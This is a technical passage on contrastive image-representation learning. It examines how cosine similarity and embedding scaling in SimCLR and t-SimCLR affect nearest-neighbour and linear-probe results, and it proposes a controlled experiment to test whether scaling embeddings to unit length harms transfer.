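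Some penalties on the weights give all these versions the same training loss, so the cosine values are arbitrary. Other penalties make the solution unique, but the penalty then determines the cosines, which its designer may not have intended.

SimCLR's embeddings avoid this problem because the loss uses their cosine similarity, but its representations do not. An encoder could multiply one number in the representation by 10, and the first layer of the projection head could undo it, leaving the loss unchanged. A nearest-neighbour test that compares representations by cosine similarity would give different results for the original and rescaled encoders. A linear probe without a weight penalty would give the same results for both, since it can rescale its weights to compensate.

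Losses based on distance also don't determine the angles between embeddings. Adding the same vector to every t-SimCLR embedding changes the angles but not the distances. t-SimCLR led by 10 points in a nearest-neighbour test on CIFAR-100, but that test used cosine similarity, which depends on those angles. The linear-probe gain of 1.7 points is therefore the safer estimate of how much better its features were.

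### An experiment that would isolate cosine similarity

The clearest test would vary the scaling and the shape of the similarity function separately. The studies of self-supervised image encoders described here fill only part of the grid:

| | Exponential function | t-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings scaled to length one | SimCLR, MoCo v2 | Not tested |
| Embeddings keep their lengths | Lee, without separate tuning | t-SimCLR, t-MoCo-v2 |

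The left column is the test of cosine similarity. InfoNCE is equivalent to a loss with squared Euclidean distance on the sphere, so a researcher can use that distance throughout and change only the scaling. The t-distribution in the missing cell can use it too. All four versions should have the same encoder, augmentations, denominator and batch normalisation.

Each version would need its own search over temperature, learning rate and weight decay, with the same number of trials. The search should choose settings by accuracy on held-out ImageNet images, without using the downstream datasets. Several pretraining runs per version would show how much of a two-point difference is noise. A fifth version could keep cosine similarity but multiply each embedding's gradient by the embedding's length, to test whether any benefit of removing the scaling is only faster training.

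The transfer tests should include linear probes, fine-tuning and shifted data, at both 200 and 800 epochs. If transfer improves down the left column while ImageNet accuracy stays level, the scaling is what harms transfer. If it improves only from left to right, the improvement comes from the heavy tail, and cosine similarity could stay. The comparison should also include a well-tuned network trained from scratch. If the scaled version did worse than that network and the unscaled version did not, cosine similarity would be a cause of negative transfer.
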